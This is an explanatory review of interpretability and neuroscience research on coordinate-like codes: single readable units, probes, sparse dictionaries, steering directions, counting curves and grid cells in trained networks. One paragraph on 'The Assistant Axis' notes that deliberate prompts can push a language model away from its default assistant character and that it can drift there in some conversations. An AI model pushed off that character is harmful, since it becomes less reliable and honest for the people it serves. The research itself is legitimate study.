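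CLIP's training on captioned images may explain why a single unit responds to Spider-Man's costume, to cartoons of him and to his written name. The theorem that a network can't find the meaningful factors from unlabelled data doesn't apply here, because captions are a kind of label. If thousands of captions contain the words "Spider-Man", a unit that responds to everything those words accompany is useful for matching images with captions. The costume, the cartoon and the lettering have almost no pixels in common, so a unit tuned to appearance couldn't respond to all three.

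The unit's name is too narrow, however, because the unit also responds to photographs of real spiders. CLIP has no exact counterpart to the human "Jennifer Aniston neuron", but one of its units responds to the television series *Friends* and to her as part of it. Both units respond to several associated things, much as some human neurons respond to both Bill and Hillary Clinton.

A concept unit could still encode an axis, since a high threshold could keep it quiet everywhere but at the far end. The strongest responses can't show whether unit 244's activity rises gradually towards that end, so one has to look at weak and intermediate responses, for instance to other superheroes in red and blue. A few striking examples also don't show how common such units are. Most of CLIP's units could be as hard to interpret as those in other networks, and Mahner and colleagues' finding that CLIP's similarities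 between images still tend to reflect appearance is a reason not to generalise from the Spider-Man unit to the whole layer.

### Directions or regions

Because superposition can spread a feature over many units, some researchers now look for meaningful directions instead of studying single units. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. They expressed its activations as sparse mixtures of features from a learned dictionary and studied how those features are arranged in the activation space.

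Marking out the objects in a picture relied on features for boundaries, while estimating depth relied on three families of cues that work with one eye closed. Some features came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, forming the positive and negative ends of an axis. This looks rather like the axis of a face cell, which runs from one kind of face through the average to the opposite kind. A dictionary whose features can't take negative values needs two entries to describe such an axis, so features listed separately can be opposite directions of the same coordinate.

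The position of a patch within the picture took up only two dimensions, the same number as a flat picture has coordinates. This is about as close to a literal coordinate system as anything in these networks. The two dimensions are directions in the activation space of the whole population and needn't coincide with two individual units.

Fel and colleagues doubt that all concepts are directions, though. Their argument starts from attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different patches. Each attention head takes a weighted average of lists of numbers, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output always lies between the lists it averages. If one head can output anything between a "rabbit" point and a "horse" point, its outputs fill a line segment. If a second head does the same for brown and white, the possible sums of their outputs fill a parallelogram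 (the Minkowski sum of the two segments), with a brown rabbit at one corner and a white horse at the opposite one. On this account, a concept is a region of the shape, such as the part near the rabbit end.

The two accounts agree when there are only a few landmarks. With three landmarks at the corners of a triangle, say rabbit, horse and fish, the share of rabbit in the mixture rises linearly from 0 along the opposite side to 1 at the rabbit corner, so a linear probe could read it and a single unit could encode it. But with four landmarks at the corners of a square, in the order rabbit, horse, fish, bird, the centre is both an equal mixture of rabbit and fish and an equal mixture of horse and bird. No decoder, linear or otherwise, can tell from that point alone whether the mixture contains any rabbit.

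Fel and colleagues report some signs of this geometry in DINOv2, but it remains a proposal. Attention is only one part of a transformer layer, and the other steps don't take averages, so activations needn't stay inside the shape. The accounts' predictions differ past the corner. If "rabbit" is a direction, pushing an activation further along it should strengthen whatever the later layers do with rabbits. If it is a region, the same push takes the activation outside the range that the attention heads can produce, and there is no particular reason to expect the later layers to respond to it as a rabbit.

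## Language models: coordinates for words and sentences

Tsao's 2017 remark also mentioned sentences, which have no equivalent of the 50 numbers that describe a face. Changing one word of a sentence usually changes more than one thing. For example, replacing "alarm" with "children" in "The guard raised the alarm" also changes what "raised" means and what is likely to come next.

Researchers therefore pick one quantity they can measure for many texts and look for its coordinates in a model's activations. The quantity might be the latitude of a town, the date of a song, the number of characters in a line or the grammatical distance between two words. This method can test whether a linear decoder can read the quantity (claim 1) and whether single units vary with it (claim 4). It is a poor test of whether a unit has a single axis (claim 2), because nobody can vary the rest of the text in known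 steps.

### One unit for sentiment

The best-known readable unit in a language model dates from the same year as the face-cell paper. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than today's language models, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read each review one byte (roughly one character) at a time, updated its 4,096 units and predicted the next byte. Its training used no labels for whether a review was favourable.

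Radford and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the units to sort reviews into positive and negative, with a penalty like the one in lasso regression. A simple threshold on one unit classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, almost as many as the 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Parde and colleagues found the opposite for gender in a face network, where no single unit carried much of the information.

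The unit also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 while the network generated new reviews, the reviews were favourable. When they fixed it at −1, the reviews were mostly complaints, with an occasional kind sentence.

It is less clear whether the unit is a coordinate in Tsao's sense. Its activations on film reviews formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative, but a test with only two classes can't show whether the unit tracks degrees of sentiment or only separates positive from negative. Product reviews are also unusually favourable training data for producing such a unit, because the writer's opinion helps predict nearly everything that follows. A separate sentiment unit would be less useful to a network trained on all kinds of text.

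### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for quantities with a natural scale in the activations of the Llama-2 models. They gave the models tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures, songs, films and books, along with newspaper headlines, and recorded the activations at the end of each one. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict the latitude and longitude of each place and a date for each of the other items.

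The table gives results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. For each name, the error is the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true position than its own prediction is, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

| Quantity | R² of the linear probe | Error in the usual test | Error when the probe's training leaves out the whole region or period |
|---|---|---|---|
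| Places in the world | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, reaching 0.93 for the world and 0.84 for historical figures. A linear decoder can therefore recover almost all of the model's information about these quantities, as claim 1 requires.

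The last column addresses the serious objection that the probe might supply the map itself. A model might have only a yes-or-no feature for each country and no information about where the countries are. A probe could still give the feature for Norway a weight of 65 and the feature for Kenya a weight of 0, which would put every Norwegian town at 65 degrees north and every Kenyan town on the equator. The probe would score well, but the geography would have come from its training data.

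A probe of this kind can't place Norwegian towns accurately if its training never included any. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, the error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The predictions were in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence for a real map, because the model could have broader features, such as one for Scandinavia, that help to place an unseen country. The evidence for dates is better, because leaving out a century or decade barely changed the error, though leaving out a year of headlines changed it slightly.

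Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single units whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One unit in the smallest Llama-2 model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held this unit at different values while the model completed a sentence such as "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed.

The labels for such units may still be wrong. When Gurnee and Tegmark set one "space neuron" to zero, the model's predictions worsened most in descriptions of climate, for example just before the code for a tropical savanna. A unit that tracks climate would correlate with latitude even if it didn't encode latitude. Correlating a unit with one chosen quantity can't distinguish between these possibilities, but a space of independent parameters would help.

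### How many units are readable

These units are selected examples, so an attempt to explain every unit of GPT-2 automatically gives a better idea of the typical one. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the explanations predicted the activations of more than 1,000 units well, with correlations of at least 0.8, but failed for the vast majority. A newer comparison also suggests that units in ordinary models are hard to explain. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used automatically written explanations to classify which texts activated a unit. The accuracy was 0.866 in a model that allowed only a few units to be active at once, 43% better than in an ordinary model of equal quality. This implies an accuracy of about 0.61 for the ordinary model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

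*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists several kinds of readable units: those that detect particular words or short phrases, those that regulate how confident a prediction is, and those that detect whether a number in a sum lies in a certain range. It also mentions families of units that recur in separately trained copies of GPT-2. These families matter most for claim 4, because arbitrary axes would probably differ between training runs.

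A unit can also be important without having an obvious meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "is" and "are". They scored each unit's contribution, kept the highest-scoring units, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. About 200 units, counting a unit once for each position in the sentence where it matters, were nearly enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing the activations of those 200 units with their averages instead removed almost all of the preference.

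Arora and colleagues also compared coordinates at two points in a transformer layer's MLP, a block of ordinary units. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each unit, then sends the results through a linear map into the residual stream. Describing the behaviour took about 100 times as many coordinates after the linear map as before it. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the angle, because the output also has fewer coordinates than the MLP has units.

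In current models, even the idea that every unit has one axis by construction needs correcting. Many of them use gated units, which compute

a = σ(g) · u

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the same inputs. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, so when g is large, the activation is close to g × u. With g = 3 and u = 3 it is about 9. If g then rises while u falls by the same amount, the activation drops to about 8 at (4, 2) and 5 at (5, 1), and it drops in the other direction too. The unit therefore has a ramp in the direction where g and u rise together and a hump at right angles to it. Chang and Tsao treated such a hump as the sign of an exemplar code. The response is still flat in every direction that changes neither g nor u, which is all but two of several thousand.

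Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a gated unit has one effective direction when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative, so they treat it as two features. They also found that the texts that activated a unit most strongly had as much in common as those for the learned features described below, but the texts that activated it more weakly covered a mix of subjects. This may partly explain why early reports found most units unreadable, since their explanations had to cover a unit's whole range of activations.

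### From units to directions and partly back

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find meaningful directions without assuming that they coincide with units. The auxiliary network rewrites a list of activations x as a weighted sum of directions d from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training minimizes the squared error of this sum, plus a penalty proportional to the total of the nonnegative strengths z. The dictionary usually has many times more entries than there are activations.

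The toy network with five features and two hidden units shows why the penalty helps. Its features' directions are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, the dictionary can describe the activations with that feature's direction at a strength of 1, or with the two neighbouring directions at strengths of about 1.62 each, which add up to the same point. The total strength is 1 in the first description and 3.24 in the second, so training favours the first, which is correct.

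The method found clear features in small models, such as a feature for DNA sequences, and researchers then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. But in 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues reported that these features did no better than logistic regression on 113 classification tasks, and Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained from different random starts learn mostly different features.

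Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial activations made by combining 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, about 20 at a time. When some directions were far more common than others, as seems to happen in real models, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is correct.

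For real models, Korznikov and colleagues froze part of the autoencoder at random values, or kept its directions close to random ones. These versions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding features for given concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

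The partly random directions could still change considerably. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allowed it to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that started perpendicular to a meaningful one could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The experiment shows that passing the usual tests doesn't establish that a dictionary is meaningful, but it doesn't show that everything in the dictionary is meaningless.

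Shabalin and Piotrowski found, more surprisingly, that many transcoder features are near copies of single units. Transcoders are relatives of the sparse autoencoder, trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. The read and write directions of these features each had a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the matching unit. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the near copies accounted for 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

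The copies also recurred more reliably than other features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, only about 22,000 features appeared in both, and roughly half of those were copies of units. Copies made up an even larger share of the shared features in smaller dictionaries. They also accounted for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder and the block on how a small change in input affects the output.

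Some things seem to need directions that mix units. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase for about 76% of 1,500 common two-word phrases, while single units almost never did. No single unit in the examined layer was dedicated to the colour red, but some transcoder features that each combined two to four units were. The copies are also rare in early layers, and the main results come from models with at most 27 billion parameters that use all their units for every word. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which have far more units and use only some of them at a time. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, single units matched 20% of the phrases.

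MLP units in later layers are better candidates for coordinates than most researchers had assumed. The same isn't true of the residual stream.

### Distances in a sentence's grammar

A sentence does have one structure with built-in distances: its grammar, which linguists describe as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The cat chases the mouse", "cat" and "mouse" both depend on "chases", and each "the" depends on the noun after it. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "cat" and "mouse" are 2 apart and the two instances of "the" are 4 apart.

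Hewitt and Manning proposed in 2019 that language models store these distances. Their structural probe looks for a matrix B that makes the following true for every pair of words in a sentence:

d(i, j) ≈ |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

Here d is the distance in the tree, and hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's activations for the two words. The right-hand side is a squared distance because ordinary distances can't match every tree. If three words are linked directly to one verb, each would have to be directly opposite both of the others, which is impossible. Squared distances match the tree when each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others. For example, "chases" could be at (0, 0, 0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "mouse" at (0, 1, 0, 0), the first "the" at (1, 0, 1, 0) and the second at (0, 1, 0, 1). The squared distance between "cat" and "mouse" is then 1 + 1 = 2, and between the two instances of "the"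 it is 4, as in the tree.

The structural probe's distances don't distinguish a subject from an object. For example, "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have trees of the same shape. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues added direction in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). Their polar probe also learns a matrix, but it is trained to make links of the same type point the same way and links of different types perpendicular. The link between a verb and its subject should then have one direction in every sentence, and the link between a verb and its object another.

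The two goals can conflict. In the example, both links to "the" are of the same type, so both should be the same step. This puts the two occurrences of "the" at (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the squared distance between them is 2 instead of 4. Directly linked words are still the closest pairs, so the tree can be recovered, but a perfect code for types can't also be a perfect code for tree distances.

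Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the probe on sentences from English websites, which linguists had annotated. They measured how well the angle between two links showed whether the links were of the same type. Guessing would score 50% and perfect separation 100%.

| Activations compared | Score for the type of link |
|---|---|
| With the polar probe | 95% |
| Without any probe | 80% |
| With the structural probe | 74% |
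| With a polar probe trained on an untrained model | 50% |

At the best layer, the polar probe recovered 63% of links with the correct type and direction in Llama-2 7B, 61% in Mistral 7B and 70% in BERT-large, an older model that uses the context on both sides of each word. The polar probe matched the structural probe at finding which words are linked. It worked best with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the models' activations have.

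The untrained model is a useful control because it shows that the probe can't produce the pattern from arbitrary activations, but it doesn't show that the trained model has a system of coordinates for grammar. The score of 80% without a probe probably reflects clusters of nouns, verbs and other word classes, and a probe could build much of its geometry from such clusters. A stricter control would be to train the same probe on invented relations between the same words and check that it fails.

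Even a successful probe supports only a loose form of claim 3, about distances. The matrix B may stretch some directions and discard others, so the tree distances correspond to distances in a space the experimenter fitted, not to distances between the model's original activations. Park and colleagues argue that a model's predictions don't determine the distances in its final layer, which is another reason to distinguish the two.

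### Circles, helices and a counting curve

The codes described so far are straight, or were studied with probes that fit straight lines. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week around one circle and the months of the year around another. If the months are 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, December is 0.52 from January and 2 from June. On a straight scale from 1 to 12, December and January would be at opposite ends. Adding months on the circle is a rotation, so adding four months to November, at 330 degrees, is a turn of 120 degrees that ends at 90 degrees, or March.

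A circle takes up two dimensions, and neither gives the month by itself. The horizontal coordinate, for example, is 0 for both March and September. The month corresponds to the angle around the circle, which no single straight axis measures.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described a helix for numbers, which combines position around a circle with position along a line. If one turn takes ten numbers, 29 and 39 have the same angle because they end in the same digit, but different heights. Single units may take part in such a code. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 units in one layer, which respond in cycles of various lengths. Removing the contributions of the transcoder features that match these units cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

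The most detailed case is a curve for counting characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives words and pieces of words, not letters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line has, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits.

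A linear probe could read the number of characters in the line with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The probe was nearly perfect because it found a direction along which the curve rises steadily, even though the curve is far from a straight line. By the standard of most of the studies described so far, the probe result alone would have settled that the model has an axis for the count.

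Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. A straight code for 150 counts needs either very large activations at one end or neighbouring counts so close together that noise would blur them. A curve also makes it easier to compare the current count with the line width. An attention head makes this comparison with a dot product, and it has to become active when the count approaches the width. With a straight code, the dot product is the count times the width, so it keeps growing with the count and doesn't peak near the width.

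A circle with 2 degrees per character shows how rotation solves this. A line width of 50 sits at 100 degrees. If a head first turns the current count forward by 10 degrees, the dot product is

cos(2i + 10° − 100°)

where i is the count. It peaks at 1 when i is 45, five characters before the end, and the same turn works for any line width. But the peak is broad, and counts of 40 and 50 both give 0.98. A second head that turns the count by 30 degrees gives 0.98 for a count of 40 and 0.87 for 50, so the two heads together can tell them apart. Gurnee and colleagues found several such heads with different offsets in the model. The real curve bends more sharply than a circle, which makes neighbouring counts easier to separate.

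The geometry becomes nearly straight again for the final decision. The number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along roughly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations scored 0.91 at separating the two cases in real text, where guessing scores 0.5.

### Local tuning and ramps

Ten features from a sparse dictionary follow the counting curve, each active over one stretch of it. For example, one responds between about 35 and 55 characters, and the next between about 45 and 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings.

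A unit whose activation rises with the character count gives some information about every count, but neighbouring counts produce almost the same activation. A unit tuned to 45 characters better separates counts near 45 and is silent for most other counts. By Chang and Tsao's test, with the count as the stimulus, the first unit has an axis code and the second has an exemplar code.

Both can come from the same calculation. Suppose a unit measures how far the activations lie in the direction of count 45 on the circle, and subtracts 0.9. With negative values set to zero, its output is

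max(0, cos(2° × (i − 45)) − 0.9)

This is positive only from 33 to 57 characters, with a peak at 45. In the plane of the circle, the unit's response changes along a single straight axis and stays constant along the null space perpendicular to it, but plotted against the number of characters, the same response rises and then falls. As with faces, the kind of code depends on the space in which the response is described.

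Some of these local responses belong to single units. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight features with clear peaks at particular positions in the line, seven of which each tracked a single unit's response. This is good evidence for readable units, although they mark places on a curve rather than distances along an axis.

The curve is also evidence against claim 3. Nearby counts have similar activations, but as the counts move further apart, the similarity falls, turns negative, and then becomes positive again. The distance between activations therefore reflects the difference between two counts only when the counts are close.

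### Moving activations along a direction

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the counting curve by intervening on a line of 42 characters, with a limit of 50 and "aluminum." as the next word. The model predicted a line break because the next word needs ten characters, too many to fit. When they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, the model's prediction about the break changed. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to produce this effect. Deleting those dimensions did little harm to the model's predictions except where the next item was a line break.

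Gurnee and colleagues also stopped the model from predicting the line break by inserting the characters "@@" into the line without changing its length. Programmers use "@@" to mark sections in lists of changes to code, and some attention heads treated it as a possible start of the line. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had a smaller effect.

The more common kind of intervention, called steering, adds a multiple of one direction to the activations:

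h → h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is the size of the push. This method suits a code that lies along a straight line, but on a circular code it moves the activation off the circle. For example, on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway along the line from December to March has a length of only 0.71 and matches no month. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another avoids this problem because it moves the activation to a new point on the curve.

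Steering has extended the idea of a coordinate well beyond facts about words. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a language model's default character, the helpful assistant, to one direction in its activations. Deliberate prompts can push the model away from the assistant end of this direction, and it can also drift during some ordinary conversations. The direction resembles the axis of a face cell in that it describes a range of characters by degrees. However, it belongs to the population of units, and *The Assistant Axis* does not claim that a single unit measures it.

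A direction that changes a behaviour may not be the one the model normally uses to produce it. If v has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for another feature, moving the activations by 10 along v also moves them by 3 along that direction, which may produce part of the effect. The test is more convincing when small changes in α produce graded changes in the behaviour, other behaviour stays the same, and random vectors of the same length have no effect.

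### Human neurons and the meaning of words

Neurosurgeons have recorded from single neurons in people using language for decades, mostly during operations for epilepsy. In *Human Temporal Cortical Single Neuron Activity during Language*, Ojemann (2013) reviewed recordings made while patients named objects and read words. About the same proportion of neurons changed their activity on each side of the brain, although one side is usually dominant for language. Individual neurons belonged to different networks for naming, for reading, and for naming in different languages. Much of the activity accompanied learning and remembering words, and many neurons were less active during well-practised tasks.

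These recordings show when neurons take part in language, but not whether they have coordinates for meaning. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* by recording neurons as people understood language. Franch and colleagues also compared neurons recorded during speech with embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words.

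A neuron's responses to words can be fitted to an embedding, as Chang and Tsao fitted the responses of face cells to a 50-dimensional face space. But an embedding may have thousands of dimensions, and a patient hears a limited number of different words in a session, so the fit needs a strong penalty on the weights or a smaller space. A word's sound, length and frequency can also correlate with its meaning, so the embedding should predict the neuron's responses better than those properties do.

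As with pictures, a good fit would not show that any single unit of the network matches the neuron. Two models can also give different embeddings for the same word. Most current models change a word's activations according to the sentence around it, so a neuron may fit one layer or one context better than another.

The face cells in Shi and colleagues' recordings took about a tenth of a second to switch axes. A spoken word often lasts longer than that, so a neuron's axis for meaning might change while the person is still hearing the word.

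## Networks designed or trained to have coordinate codes

Most of the codes described so far appeared in networks trained for other purposes. Researchers could also design a network to use a code from the brain, or training might produce that code without anyone designing it in. Grid cells are the best test case because neuroscientists had described their code in detail before anyone looked for it in a trained network.

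### How grid cells measure position

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Researchers first described them in rats in 2005. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room. These places form a hexagonal lattice, in which each place has six equally distant neighbours. The cells form a handful of modules. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

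As a rat walks in a straight line, a grid cell fires, stops and fires again. It therefore doesn't have an axis code for position, which would make its firing rate keep rising. Hippocampal place cells, many of which fire in only one place, have something closer to an exemplar code.

To see why the repetition is useful, suppose an animal is in a corridor with six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and has five cells in two modules. In one module, one cell fires at even positions and the other at odd ones. In the other module, the cells fire at 0 and 3, at 1 and 4, and at 2 and 5. Only position 4 activates both the "even" cell and the "1 and 4" cell. A step to the right always activates the next cell in each module, so the animal can use the same rule everywhere to update its estimate of its position. Tracking position by adding up one's own movements is called path integration. Covering this corridor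 with place cells would take six cells, just one more, but modules of 5, 7 and 9 cells can distinguish 315 positions with 21 cells.

However, a linear decoder can't read the position from this code. In the corridor, the best one has an R² of only 0.31, although the pair of active cells always identifies the position exactly. So the brain's best-known coordinate code satisfies neither claim 1, on linear decoding, nor claim 2, on single axes.

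*Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* calls the grid code a "metric for coding space". In a loose sense, a regular lattice resembles the marks on a ruler. Some theorists also use the word in the strict sense of claim 3, but only for small steps:

|g(x + Δx) − g(x)| ≈ s|Δx|

Here g(x) is the list of activations at position x, Δx is the step and s is a constant. Suppose two modules each represent position along a corridor as a point on a circle of radius 1, completing a full turn every 40 cm in the first module and every 56 cm in the second. A step of 1 cm then changes the activations by 0.19 and a step of 2 cm by 0.38, as the formula requires. But a step of 20 cm changes them by 2.69 and a step of 40 cm by only 1.56, because the first module has returned to its starting point. The change in activations is therefore proportional to distance only for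 short steps, and the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same limitation.

*Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) built this local property into recurrent networks by rescaling the velocity input so that equal steps in any direction change the activations by the same amount. Hexagonal patterns appeared in several types of network. Grid patterns in animals are less regular. They bend along the walls of a trapezoidal room, have a smaller spacing near boundaries and shift in response to rewards, according to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026).

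### Grid-like units in trained networks

*Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes a hand-designed network that turns velocity and heading into grid-like responses. A network trained only to track its position might also develop such responses.

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to output position in a two-dimensional arena from velocity inputs. Some units developed grid-like patterns, and others responded near borders or in parallel bands, as some real neurons do. However, Dorrell and Whittington note that the grids were often square.

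In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues reported grid-like units in a network that they then used for navigation. According to Nautilus' *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells*, all the networks they tested could learn to reach a goal in a maze, but when a barrier disappeared, only those with grid units took the new shortcut. This is the best evidence that a brain-like coordinate code helped a network navigate. But the experiment compared whole networks, so it doesn't show that the hexagonal pattern itself helped. A later analysis also found that the patterns were no more hexagonal than smoothed random noise.

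Sorscher and colleagues, who did that analysis, also explained why grids appear. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) connected trained networks with the mathematics of pattern formation. The networks were trained to output the activity of artificial place cells, each responding around its own spot in a room. A limited number of hidden units can best reproduce these targets linearly by encoding the targets' principal components. If the place cells' responses all have the same shape, these components are waves across the room, and the shape determines which wavelength is strongest.

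A one-dimensional example shows how much the shape matters. For a simple bell-shaped bump of width 1, the strongest wave is infinitely long, which means no pattern at all. Now take a bump of height 2 and width 1, and subtract a bump of height 1 and width 2, which leaves a peak with a trough on either side. The strength of a wave with frequency k is proportional to

2·exp(−k²/2) − 2·exp(−2k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and greatest at k ≈ 0.96, a wavelength of about 6.5, so the hidden units should develop a repeating pattern with that spacing. In two dimensions, waves of this length can run in any direction. The theory predicts that units whose activations can't be negative will combine three of them, at 60 degrees to one another, into a hexagonal lattice.

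### What 11,000 networks did

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested how often training produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a square arena 2.2 m wide, varying the network type, nonlinear function, optimiser and target output. A network passed if its average error was below 10 cm. They counted it as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry.

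According to MIT News, nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but about 10% of those had grid-like units. The sweep concentrated on settings that had produced grids before, so these percentages don't apply to path-integrating networks in general. The differences between targets are more informative.

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Cartesian or polar coordinates | No |
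| Place cells with a simple bump | No |
| Place cells with a bump and a surrounding trough | Rarely |
| One particular version of that shape, the "difference of softmaxes" | Yes, at suitable widths |
| The same version with varied widths and several bumps per cell | No |

The last row is awkward for a theory of real grid cells, because real place cells have firing fields of varying width and often fire in several places. The networks in that row tracked position as accurately as those with uniform targets. Even with the successful target, the grids usually formed one module instead of several, and the experimenter's choice of width determined their spacing.

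Schaeffer and colleagues also found that earlier papers on grid-like units described the target as a difference of two bumps of equal height but used a different target in their code. In the one-dimensional example, equal heights change the strength to exp(−k²/2) − 2·exp(−2k²), which has its greatest magnitude at k = 0, so no pattern should appear. None did when Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the equal-height target. When they searched the range of unequal heights that should work in theory, only one run out of 1,086 had better grid scores than the "difference of softmaxes". Two runs with the same settings as that one but different random starting points did poorly.

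In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied that all this agreed with their theory, and that grids appear robustly when the theory predicts them and not otherwise. They showed that grids survive small changes in the target's width. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), however, the reply covered only widths from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues repeated their own sweep from 8 to 20 cm with networks as large as those in the reply, and again found that the grids were highly sensitive to the width.

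Schaeffer and colleagues also examined new code in which simple bumps produced square lattices. When they reduced or removed dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, the lattices disappeared but the network still tracked its position well. According to the theory, non-negative activations favour hexagons, but in their networks non-negativity increased the scores for square patterns more than those for hexagonal ones.

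Both sides accept that the target must have the right shape. Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains why most targets fail to produce grids, but the targets that should work according to the theory don't reliably produce them. The critics are right that path integration alone doesn't produce grids.

### What tracking position adds

Dorrell and Whittington, who also worked on the energy argument for separate factors, are less concerned about the narrow range of settings, since the brain could use those settings. They object more to the trough, because real place cells fit a simple bump better. They also point out that networks can develop hexagons from these targets without tracking movement, but the lattices of different units are then rotated by about 30 degrees relative to one another. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in a real module. This makes sense because the rule "a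 step right activates the next cell" works only if all the lattices in a module match.

A network develops several modules only if the training objective also stops rewarding it for separating positions whose activations are already far apart. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models, including their own, that produce several aligned modules without having them built in. Even their model tends to produce place cells instead when it has plenty of neurons.

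The networks may also track position differently from brains. Two groups found that ordinary recurrent networks track position using units that respond in bands, and can do so without their grid units. A grid unit in those networks could match a grid cell well without helping to track position. In animals, disrupting grid cells impairs path integration, though the evidence is less clear than Dorrell and Whittington first suggested. They agreed to tone down the claim after reviewers at the journal eLife objected that they had overstated the evidence.

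*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) trains a recurrent network to predict what it will sense next from distorted earlier observations and its own movements, without giving it its position as a target. Both grid and place cells appear in its hidden layers. Each unit has to be either excitatory or inhibitory, as most neurons are, so the result depends on constraints as well as on the task. Other designers build the code in. *REMI* (2025), a model of memory and planning, trains some of its units directly on simulated grid-cell responses.

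The dispute also produced a warning about comparisons between brains and networks. Linear regression on these networks' units had predicted recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did, even though the networks had few grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the predictions depend on how many dimensions a network's activations fill, which they measure by

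(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

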